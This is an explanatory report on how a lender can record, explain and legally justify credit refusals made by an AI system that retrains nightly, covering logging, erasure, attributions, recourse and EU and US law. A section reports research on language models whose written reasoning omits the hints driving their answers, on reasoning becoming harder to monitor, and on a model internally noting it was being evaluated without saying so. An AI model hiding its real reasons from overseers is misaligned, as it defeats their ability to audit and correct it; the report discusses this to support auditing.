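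A separate recorder also has to be hard to bypass. Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a network whose only exit was their recording program, and no attempt to connect outside succeeded in 84 runs. For the lender, that would mean routing requests to the credit bureau and the hosted language model through a gateway that logs them. If the gateway failed, the lender would have to either pause decisions or make some without a complete record. For loan applications, a short delay seems preferable.

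Moving the recorder out of the AI system's reach does not stop the lender from altering the log. Dai and colleagues addressed this by comparing their ledger with the model supplier's stored copies of 708 calls, all of which matched exactly. A lender could ask its supplier for the same access, but the supplier's copies would not show changes to the lender's own scoring model.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

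The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. The lender could sometimes refuse, for example while the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. But it cannot keep an application forever simply because deleting it would break a hash chain.

A common solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The lender would encrypt each payload, such as an application or a note, with its own key and store the encrypted file separately. The chain would contain a short record with the payload's hash. To erase the payload, the lender would destroy the key. Nobody could then read the encrypted file, but the chain would still verify because its records would be unchanged.

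The Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the event key alone is useless, because the operator can calculate it again. The operator also has to destroy or replace the epoch key, after making sure it can still read the other events. The published formula calculates the epoch key from a master secret, so an operator that kept the secret could recreate the epoch key too. An independent random key for each payload would take more storage but make erasing one payload much simpler.

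The hash left in the chain needs protection too, because someone could work out a short payload by hashing guesses until one matches. The lender can add a long random value, called a salt, to the payload before hashing it, and delete the salt when it destroys the key.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on blockchains in July 2026. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) cover the main techniques:

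- **Encryption:** destroying the key makes the data unintelligible, unless someone has already obtained the key or later breaks the encryption. Encrypted personal data remain personal data.
- **Salted or keyed hashes:** these also count as personal data. After deletion of the salt or key, it should no longer be possible to link the hash to the original, provided that the method was sound and the secret had not leaked.
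- **Cryptographic commitments:** these codes bind a company to a value without revealing it. With a "perfectly hiding" scheme, the code left behind is useless once the company deletes the original data and the secret needed to check it.

The EDPB considers destroying the key useful but does not automatically count it as erasure. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even in encrypted or hashed form. After a valid erasure request, the company must make any data on the chain effectively anonymous and cannot use the technical impossibility of deletion as an excuse. The board recommends considering other tools if a company does not need a blockchain's strong integrity.

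In separate draft guidelines on anonymisation, EDPB (2026) notes that encryption differs from anonymisation because it is meant to be reversible. A company has to consider whether anyone with access to the encrypted data could decrypt it by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the lender once gave an auditor the key to an application, destroying its own copy of the key would not be enough.

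The blockchain guidelines apply only in part to a chain that one organisation creates and controls for itself, and an ordinary private log is not a blockchain. The lender can also delete the encrypted file from its own storage, which is safer than destroying the key alone. Destroying the key is most useful for copies that are hard to delete, such as those in backups or write-once storage. If the lender anchors its log publicly, it should publish only a root that covers many salted records. The guidelines do not discuss Merkle roots specifically, so whether such a root could still count as personal data is open to argument.

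Erasing note 204 would still prevent a full replay of the applicant's case. But if the lender had encrypted the note separately, it could read the rest of her trace and show that the system had retrieved a note.

An auditor who finds an unreadable payload also needs to know whether the lender erased it lawfully or destroyed awkward evidence. The lender should log each erasure as a new event, with the reason, the date and the person who approved it, but not the erased data. For routine deletion at the end of a retention period, Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger check. Their log labels events with attributes, which could include an expiry date, and lets its keeper prove that only events that met the agreed rule were deleted.

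## How can a decision be explained after the model has changed?

With an intact trace and a saved copy of the March model, the lender can start to answer the applicant, but her question in May could mean several things. She may want to know why the system refused her on 3 March, which depends only on the system's state at the time. She may want to know what has changed since then, which requires the lender to compare two versions. Or she may want to know how to get a loan, which depends on the model that assesses her next application, and that model may not exist yet.

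Explaining the old decision, explaining the update and advising the applicant are separate tasks, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

### One applicant under two rules

A simplified version of the lender makes the difference easy to see. Its scoring model uses two inputs: annual income in tens of thousands of euros, and years in the current job. In March it approves anyone for whom

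2 × income + years ≥ 10

By May, retraining has shifted the weights, and it approves anyone for whom

income + 2 × years ≥ 10

The applicant earns €30,000 and has two years in her job, so her values are (3, 2). The average applicant's values are (4, 3). To keep the arithmetic simple, neither set of values changes between March and May.

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, to show how much each one raised or lowered it. A common method uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The lender starts with the average applicant, swaps in this applicant's own values one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each swap. The order of the swaps can affect the result, so the lender averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

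φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the average. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In such a model the order makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

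φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

which is the weight times the gap between her value and the average. For the two rules, this gives:

| | March rule | May rule |
|---|---|---|
| Her score (10 needed) | 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, refused | 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, refused |
| Average applicant's score | 11 | 10 |
| Contribution of income | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | 1 × (3 − 4) = −1 |
| Contribution of years in job | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 |
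| Her score if income rises to 4 | 10, approved | 8, refused |
| Income she needs, same years | 4 | 6 |
| Years she needs, same income | 4 | 3.5 |

She is refused under both rules, but the main reason changes from income to time in the job. If an employee ran an explanation tool on the May model, the tool would give her short time in the job as the main reason, which is wrong for the March decision. The outcome would not reveal the mistake, because the May model also produces a refusal.

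"You would have been approved with an income of €40,000" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It will always be true of the March decision, but it is wrong as advice in May because the updated model would give her a score of 8 with that income, and she would not be approved.

The contributions also depend on the average used for comparison. If the lender applied the March rule but took the average income from later data, where it had risen to 5, the contribution of income would double to 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The sample trace of her refusal has no field for these averages, so the lender would need to save them with each model.

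Anyone can check the contributions in a linear rule by hand. For a neural network, a tool has to estimate them, and a plausible result is weak evidence that the tool works. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. The lender could run its tool on a copy of the model with random weights. If the tool produced much the same reasons for her refusal, the lender should not give them to her.

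### How far explanations drift as a model learns

In *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP*, Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2023) measured how learning in stages affects a neural network's attributions. They calculated these with SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken commands, introducing new classes at each stage. After the last stage, they compared the SHAP values for examples from the first stage with those of a network that had learned from all the data at once.

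Networks trained only on the newest data lost accuracy on the early classes, and their explanations for those classes moved far from the reference. Replay, which mixes saved examples from earlier stages into the new training data, prevented much of this. For the first class of photographs, it reduced one measure of drift by roughly 75% to 85%, depending on the type of replay.

For the spoken commands, Cossu and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Replay raised its accuracy from about 20% to between 80% and 90%, but its explanations drifted much more than without replay. When they used a network whose recurrent part kept fixed random weights, accuracy was similar and the explanations stayed stable.

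A lender therefore cannot assume that its model's reasons have stayed the same just because its accuracy has. The size of the effect in lending is unknown, since a model updated every night sees more of the same kind of loan and does not have to learn new classes. The study also measured how far the model's explanations were from those of another network, which were not necessarily right.

If a model changes constantly, recalculating all the attributions after each update soon takes too much computation. *iSAGE* (2023) describes a method that updates its estimates step by step as the model learns. It estimates global importance, which is how much each input contributes to the model's performance over many cases. The lender could plot these estimates and see that time in the job became more important than income between March and May. It could not use the plot to explain one refusal, because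 an input that hardly matters on average may decide a particular case.

### Explaining what an update changed

One way to describe an update is to find the cases on which the old and new models disagree. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents a tool, DeltaXplainer, that labels cases by whether the two models agree, fits a decision tree to the labels and turns its branches into readable rules. For the simplified lender, one such rule could be "income between 5 and 6 and less than two years in the job". The March model approves everyone in that group and the May model refuses them all. *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe differences between two models in ordinary prose.

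Neither description would include the applicant, because both models reject her application. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) address this by comparing counterfactuals. They argue that an old and a new model will probably agree on most test cases, possibly for very different reasons, and that the reasons matter more to the person who has to approve the update.

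In March, the smallest change that would get the applicant approved, measured by straight-line distance, adds 0.8 to income and 0.4 to years in the job. In May it adds 0.6 and 1.2. The required increase in years has tripled, while the increase in income has changed much less. The cosine of the angle between the two changes is 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. Artelt and colleagues prove that for linear models this number equals the cosine of the angle between the models' weight vectors, so two counterfactuals are enough to measure how much the direction of the weights has changed.

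They tested the method on changes with a known cause. In one experiment, they divided house-price data by the level of nitrogen oxide pollution, trained a model on the cleaner areas and then refitted it on all areas. The counterfactuals for the two models differed almost entirely in the pollution input, as they should have. On phone-sensor data from people walking, the changes looked plausible, but there was no known right answer to compare them with. A lender checking an ordinary retraining would usually have no known answer either.

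Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract one model's attributions from the other's:

Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)

For the applicant, this gives +1 for income and −1 for years in the job. These changes sum to zero, but her score fell from 8 to 7 because the average applicant's score also fell by one point. Hemmat and Fatemi check for this kind of gap by comparing the sum of the changes with the change in the output.

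The paper tests the method on 45 pairs of conventional models. In five pairs the change was cosmetic, such as a different search procedure that finds the same answers, and the attributions did not change. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average gap was about 30 while the attributions had changed by about 36 in total, so subtraction did not explain the change in output well. The paper contains stray citation codes left by a chatbot, which is a reason to check its figures before relying on them. The subtraction is simple enough for a lender to test on its own models.

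### Advice that stops working

Researchers call advice on how to obtain a better decision "recourse". *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses Ferrario and Loi's term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for cases where a model update invalidates advice a person has already received. Advice telling the applicant to raise her income to €40,000 could become invalid in this way.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often such events happen. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, including one on home-equity credit. For each network, they used eight methods to generate advice on the same set of up to 250 cases that the network had decided unfavourably. They then altered every network in eight ways, with 25 variants of each, and checked whether the original advice would still succeed.

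How often the advice still worked depended heavily on how the model changed. On breast cancer data, a standard method that looks for a small input change that would alter the decision gave advice that still worked 96% of the time after slight random shifts in the network's weights. That fell to 50% when the researchers retrained the network on the same data from a different random starting point. For APΔS, a method with a statistical guarantee against small shifts in the weights, the rate fell from 94% to 11%.

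That failure does not contradict the guarantee, which never covered retraining, but it does make the guarantee less useful to a lender that retrains every night. Small random shifts changed 0.95% of the networks' predictions, whereas retraining on resampled data changed 4.9%. A lender needs to ask any vendor advertising "robust" advice which kinds of changes the advice is robust to.

The breast cancer data gave some of the worst results. On the credit data, APΔS advice remained valid in 94.7% of cases on average across all eight kinds of change, but it still failed for about one person in 19. Each test compared the original network with a single altered one. After 78 nightly updates, a model may differ from the original more than any of those altered networks did.

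RobX offers better protection against model changes, but it tends to ask people to make larger changes themselves. It directs them towards past cases where the model's favourable answer is stable, and its advice remained valid at least 99.4% of the time for every dataset and every kind of model change. On the credit data, a stricter setting raised the average distance between a person's current details and the recommended ones by 43% without making the advice more reliable.

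A high survival rate can also hide failures at the start. With one method, 93.1% of the valid advice on the wine-quality data survived, but only 72.8% of its advice had worked on the original network. The share that worked before the change and also survived it was

0.728 × 0.931 ≈ 0.68

or 68%. For the applicant, a survival rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of people who received working advice and the size of the changes it required.

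In the simplified example, some advice works under both rules. With four years in her job and the same income, she would score 10 in March and 11 in May. *ElliCE* (2026) applies this idea to a large set of models that fit the data almost equally well, and looks for advice that holds across an approximation of the whole set. This makes sense when retraining selects one of many similar models more or less by chance.

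But reaching four years would take her two more years, during which the model would retrain about 730 times. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows mathematically that both standard and robust advice can become invalid when the data follow a trend over time. If incomes and prices rise, for instance, an income high enough today may be too low in two years. The paper proposes estimating the trend from historical data and basing the advice on the expected future. This helps only partly, since the trend can change. Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests added, removed or relabelled data at random, so they reveal little about this danger.

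The lender could take responsibility for keeping its earlier advice valid. Artelt and colleagues propose making explanations "persistent" by adding earlier advice to the next model's training data as extra examples. Here the lender would add a case with the values (4, 2) and the label "approve". The new model would then be more likely to approve an applicant with those values, but approval wouldn't be guaranteed, and adding many such examples could make the model worse at predicting repayment.

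A simpler option is for the lender to promise the applicant that it will assess her under the March rule if she returns within six months with an income of €40,000 and no new debts. The lender would then bear the risk that the May model is right about short employment. If it won't promise anything, it should at least date its advice and warn her that the criteria may change before she applies again.

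### Can a language model's written reasoning serve as the explanation?

The full version of the lender's system also uses a language model to label each applicant's risk. Suppose the lender saved the reasoning this model wrote before labelling her "medium". That text comes from March, so later updates cannot affect it, and it is already in plain language. It would be an ideal explanation if it were faithful, meaning that it reflected what produced the label.

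Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. Anthropic ran such tests for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in these tests, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently left out what drove their answers, and that the rate of faithful accounts was as low as 25% for some types of hint. If the lender's model behaved similarly, a text that never mentioned note 204 would be poor evidence that the note had no effect.

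The same 2026 paper reports a keyword analysis in which words acknowledging the hint appeared in a model's private reasoning in 87.5% of cases, but in the answer shown to the user in only 28.6%. This measure is crude, because a model can mention a hint without stating that it relied on it. The gap still matters to a lender whose supplier withholds the private reasoning.

Another kind of test alters the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer despite a serious mistake in its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the text. The paper also describes an earlier study that found models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint, in which the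 prompt pushes the model to agree with the user.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the reasoning to notice what matters. A text can be entirely true and still omit an important factor. The language model might correctly write that the applicant has a short employment history and one old missed payment, but leave out the note about another borrower that changed the outcome.

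Newer models may write down less of what they compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a 3 December statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lender that upgraded its language model could therefore get more accurate labels but less informative text.

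Some researchers look inside the model for signs of unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates the model's internal computation into words at each token the model writes, then trains a classifier to recognise patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. The method can indicate where in a text the reasoning goes wrong, but it requires access to the model's internals.

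The lender can run a simpler test of its own if it can still run the March version. In the earlier example of repeated runs, note 204 clearly affected the label. The lender could read the reasoning from the 200 runs that included the note. If only 60 of those texts mentioned it, the reasoning would usually be omitting an important cause. Conversely, the texts might cite the note every time even though removing it changed nothing. The lender would then be giving the applicant a false reason.

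### Comparing the internals of two versions

A developer that has the weights of both versions can compare their internal computations, which is called model diffing. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of debt. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for two models, so researchers can look for features that are much stronger in one of them.

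Suppose a feature for "seasonal work" appears after an update. The update may have created it, or the researcher may have fed the new model more texts about seasonal work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to tell these apart. The researcher starts with an autoencoder trained on the old model and trains it further in three stages: on the old model with the new data, on the new model with the old data, and on the new model with the new data. Only features that appear exclusively in the last stage are likely to have come from the update.

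Ordinary crosscoders can miss a small, specific change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modified the method to prioritise features that differ between the two models. They tested it on ten models that researchers had trained to have a particular flaw or habit, such as treating a false claim as true. The modified method reliably found internal features that caused the trained behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as methods that don't use them.

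Those models had between one and nine billion parameters, and somebody already knew what the training had changed. A company investigating its own update would not have that knowledge. Cursor's engineers, for example, could not have known to look for Composer's habit of issuing invalid commands.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares outputs instead of activations. It groups the differences between the two models' scores for possible next tokens to reveal what the training was about. When a model had been trained on two separate topics, the method could distinguish them. According to the paper, earlier techniques either take too much computing power or work poorly on complex training.

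An update may also change a model without changing its individual features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that crosscoders assume the difference between two models can be described by features that combine by addition. The paper's hypothesis is that the difference lies at a higher level in models trained to reason, so it tries to build the new model's abilities out of the old model and a set of understandable components. If the construction performs nearly as well as the new model, the components probably capture the main difference. If it falls short, the update taught the model something the components cannot represent, and an auditor may find the shortfall useful as a rough measure of how much remains unexplained.

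Other tools produce descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists "introspection adapters", from April 2026, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned during later training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

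During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this. The researchers confirmed the case studies with independent methods. Such confirmation is needed because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or even understandable. The lender could use such a description to decide what to test next, but the description alone would not establish why the model labelled the applicant "medium".

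The teams that build these tools now have more modest aims for them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks had made disappointing progress. The team thinks most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, which are typical of agents that update themselves. A year later, Lindsey said that Anthropic's team had also shifted its focus, from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to safety work that could produce benefits within six to 18 months. Its tools for translating activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

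Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent tangle in an early image model to design faults and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the wider claim as a working hypothesis.

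Even if he is right, an investigator who can read every neuron still has to find out which ones affected the applicant's label. The most direct way is to change the activity of the suspected neurons in the March model and see whether the label changes. With a hosted model, only the supplier can do that, and only if it has kept the March version.

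## What explanation is a person legally owed, and of which version?

Keeping old models costs money, so the lender might keep the March version only if the law requires it to explain that version. The applicant's rights depend on where she applied and, under some laws, on whether an employee took part in the decision. None of the court rulings described here concerned a model that had changed between the decision and the request for reasons, so we can only infer how they apply to a model that retrains every night.

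### What the GDPR provides

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use their data, what data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal of 3 March probably qualifies, because no employee reviewed it before the letter went out. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

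A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, not in these articles, and the recital is not binding by itself.

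In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the regulation's binding articles guarantee only a general account of how a system works, not an explanation of a particular decision after it is made. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate, because a full account of a system that always gives the same output for the same input also explains each result.

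That last argument works for a locked model. The lender's system updates itself, so a general account explains the March refusal only if it describes the weights and notes in use that morning.

### SCHUFA: who makes the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scores in *SCHUFA Holding*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

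The Court held that the agency makes an automated decision by producing the score if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the company would not know how the agency had reached the score.

An agency that retrains its scoring model would therefore have to explain the model itself, and a lender that saved only the score could not explain it on the agency's behalf. The ruling may also affect companies whose human review is nominal, as with employee R-07's four-second confirmations in the earlier example. *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company passed to another, but its reasoning suggests that an authority would look at how far the employee relied on the system.

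### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must be told

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company went to court, relying on trade secrecy.

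An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand the result. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

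The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least:

- the personal data used to produce each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated under the same rule, so she could check the information.

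The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making worked and of its result. This largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the controller cannot avoid giving it by pointing to the complexity of its system.

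A complex formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court said a national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and the applicant could receive one in two sentences: "We refused you because your income and time in your job gave you 8 points and you needed 10. With an income of €40,000 and the same time in your job, you would have had 10." The full trace of her refusal would be a much less suitable reply, though an investigator might need it.

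Other parts of Article 15 entitle her to the data themselves, so she can check whether the lender had her income right. The Court's reasoning also supports giving her the credit profile the lender produced. She needs the data as well as the explanation, because a correct explanation of the model will not reveal an error in her credit file unless she can see the file.

### Does "actually applied" mean the March version?

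The Court did not discuss models that change, but its judgment gives the applicant a strong argument for an explanation of the March version. The judgment refers to the procedure used to obtain a specific result, and her result came from the March model. The right is also meant to let people contest decisions, which the Court said they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. In the simplified example, the March model refused her mainly because of her income, while the May model would refuse her mainly because of her short time in the job. If the lender gave her the May reason, she might spend weeks gathering proof of earlier employment that would do little to address the actual reason for the refusal.

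Suppose the lender runs the March application through the May system, which approves it, and sends the applicant that result with its reasons. She would be in much the same position as CK, with an account of good credit that doesn't explain her refusal. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. It also treated the difference between that result and the one given to CK as something the company had to explain.

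The lender could answer that "procedure and principles" means something more general than a set of weights. In both months it scored applicants on income and time in the job, retrained nightly on repayment data and refused anyone below a cut-off, so a description at that level would be true of both versions. The Court also accepted that a controller does not have to disclose its full algorithm.

This answer fits the wording better than the purpose. A description that applies equally to every applicant does not help one of them contest her refusal. The lender would also struggle to base a counterfactual on the May model, which would require an income of €60,000, because the Court asked what change *would have led* to a different result, and in March €40,000 would have been enough. A national court would therefore probably require an explanation of the March version, though it might not require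 the lender to rerun it.

The expert's list of comparable scores assumed that a single calculation rule could cover a whole year. The lender retrains its model nightly, so its scoring rule lasts one day and covers about 1,000 applications. If the notes count as part of the rule, it may last for only one case. The Court did not adopt the list, but an authority checking the lender's account would still have too few comparable decisions. It could instead replay the March model on other applications, provided that the lender had saved that model.

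### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. If a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides what to disclose. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret, because EU law requires case-by-case decisions.

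The procedure would suit note 204, which came from another borrower's case. An authority could read the note and let the lender tell her that information about an earlier borrower had influenced the result, without identifying that borrower. It might then ask whether the lender had a good reason to use the note against her.

The judgment is harder to apply to the hosted language model, since the lender cannot hand over weights or hidden instructions it has never had. The judgment does not address this problem. Because the Court refused to accept complexity as an excuse, a court could hold that a lender must bear the consequences of choosing a system it cannot explain. That would extend the ruling from systems that are hard to understand to systems whose internals the lender cannot access.

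### The pending amendments

EU lawmakers are considering changes to these GDPR rights, but none has taken effect. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes this proposal from the companion regulation on AI, which is already law.

The Commission wanted to redraft Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from a general ban. National governments resisted the change. By March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the governments' first draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure.

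A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It would clarify that, under the contract exception, a company may automate a decision even if an employee could have made it. This would help the lender justify automating its refusals, but it would not reduce what the lender has to explain, because the draft leaves Article 15(1)(h) unchanged.

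A proposed change to Article 12(5) could matter more to someone seeking reasons. The Commission's proposal would have let companies refuse access requests that abused GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting the person's data. A lender might have used that against an applicant who wanted reasons in order to challenge a refusal. The May draft instead refers to a demonstrated "abusive intention", with examples such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. An applicant who only wants to contest her refusal seems safer under that wording.

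EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They cannot start negotiations with the European Parliament until Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this should happen in February and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' text. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS (*Data Privacy Ranking*), so the May wording may change.

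### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk AI system. The lender is itself the deployer. A retailer that uses a hiring system built by a vendor would owe the explanation itself, but would need the vendor's help to give it.

The right under Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then get clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 could cover a refusal that an employee had properly reviewed, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR might not.

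The right has several limits:

- It covers the Annex III uses, including lending and hiring, but not critical infrastructure. AI in medical devices is outside it unless the system also falls under Annex III.
- EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, can create exceptions.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that last limit may mean that Article 86 adds little for fully automated refusals. Borrowers also have rights under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and for a review of the decision. The applicant could rely on national law implementing the directive if the directive covers her loan.

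It is not certain when Article 86 starts to apply. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III obligations but does not mention Article 86. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and its original date was 2 August 2026, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. The lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems has no effect until the rules that classify those systems apply. The lender's reading seems more workable, but a cautious company would not depend on it. The Act's exemption for older systems whose design has not significantly changed could also keep the lender's system outside Article 86 after 2027.

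The wording requires both general and case-specific information. A general account of the AI system's role could remain accurate after many retrainings, but the "main elements of the decision taken" are most naturally read as those of the March decision. A May explanation would satisfy the case-specific requirement only if the lender could show that the elements were the same. No published judgment appears to have tested this.

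### Specific reasons under US credit law

For decades, US law has required creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. If the applicant had gone to an American lender, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, would apply whether a person or a model refused her. The lender would generally have to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It could include the reasons in that notice or tell her that she may request them within 60 days, in which case it would have 30 days from her request to reply.

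The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and a creditor using a scoring system cannot leave out a principal reason. The creditor does not have to explain how a factor lowered her score, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

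This is clearer support than anything in the EU judgments for explaining a decision using the model version that made it. If the May model never scored her March application, the lender did not "actually" consider the factors that model would have used. The lender could use the May model only if its reasons happened to match those for the March decision, and it would need records from March to check.

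The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The two methods can give different answers. Under the simplified March rule, she got 6 points for income and 2 for time in the job. Suppose applicants who narrowly passed had an average income of 3 (in tens of thousands) and an average of 4.2 years in the job:

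| March rule | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Largest shortfall | | Income, 2 points | Years in job, 2.2 points |

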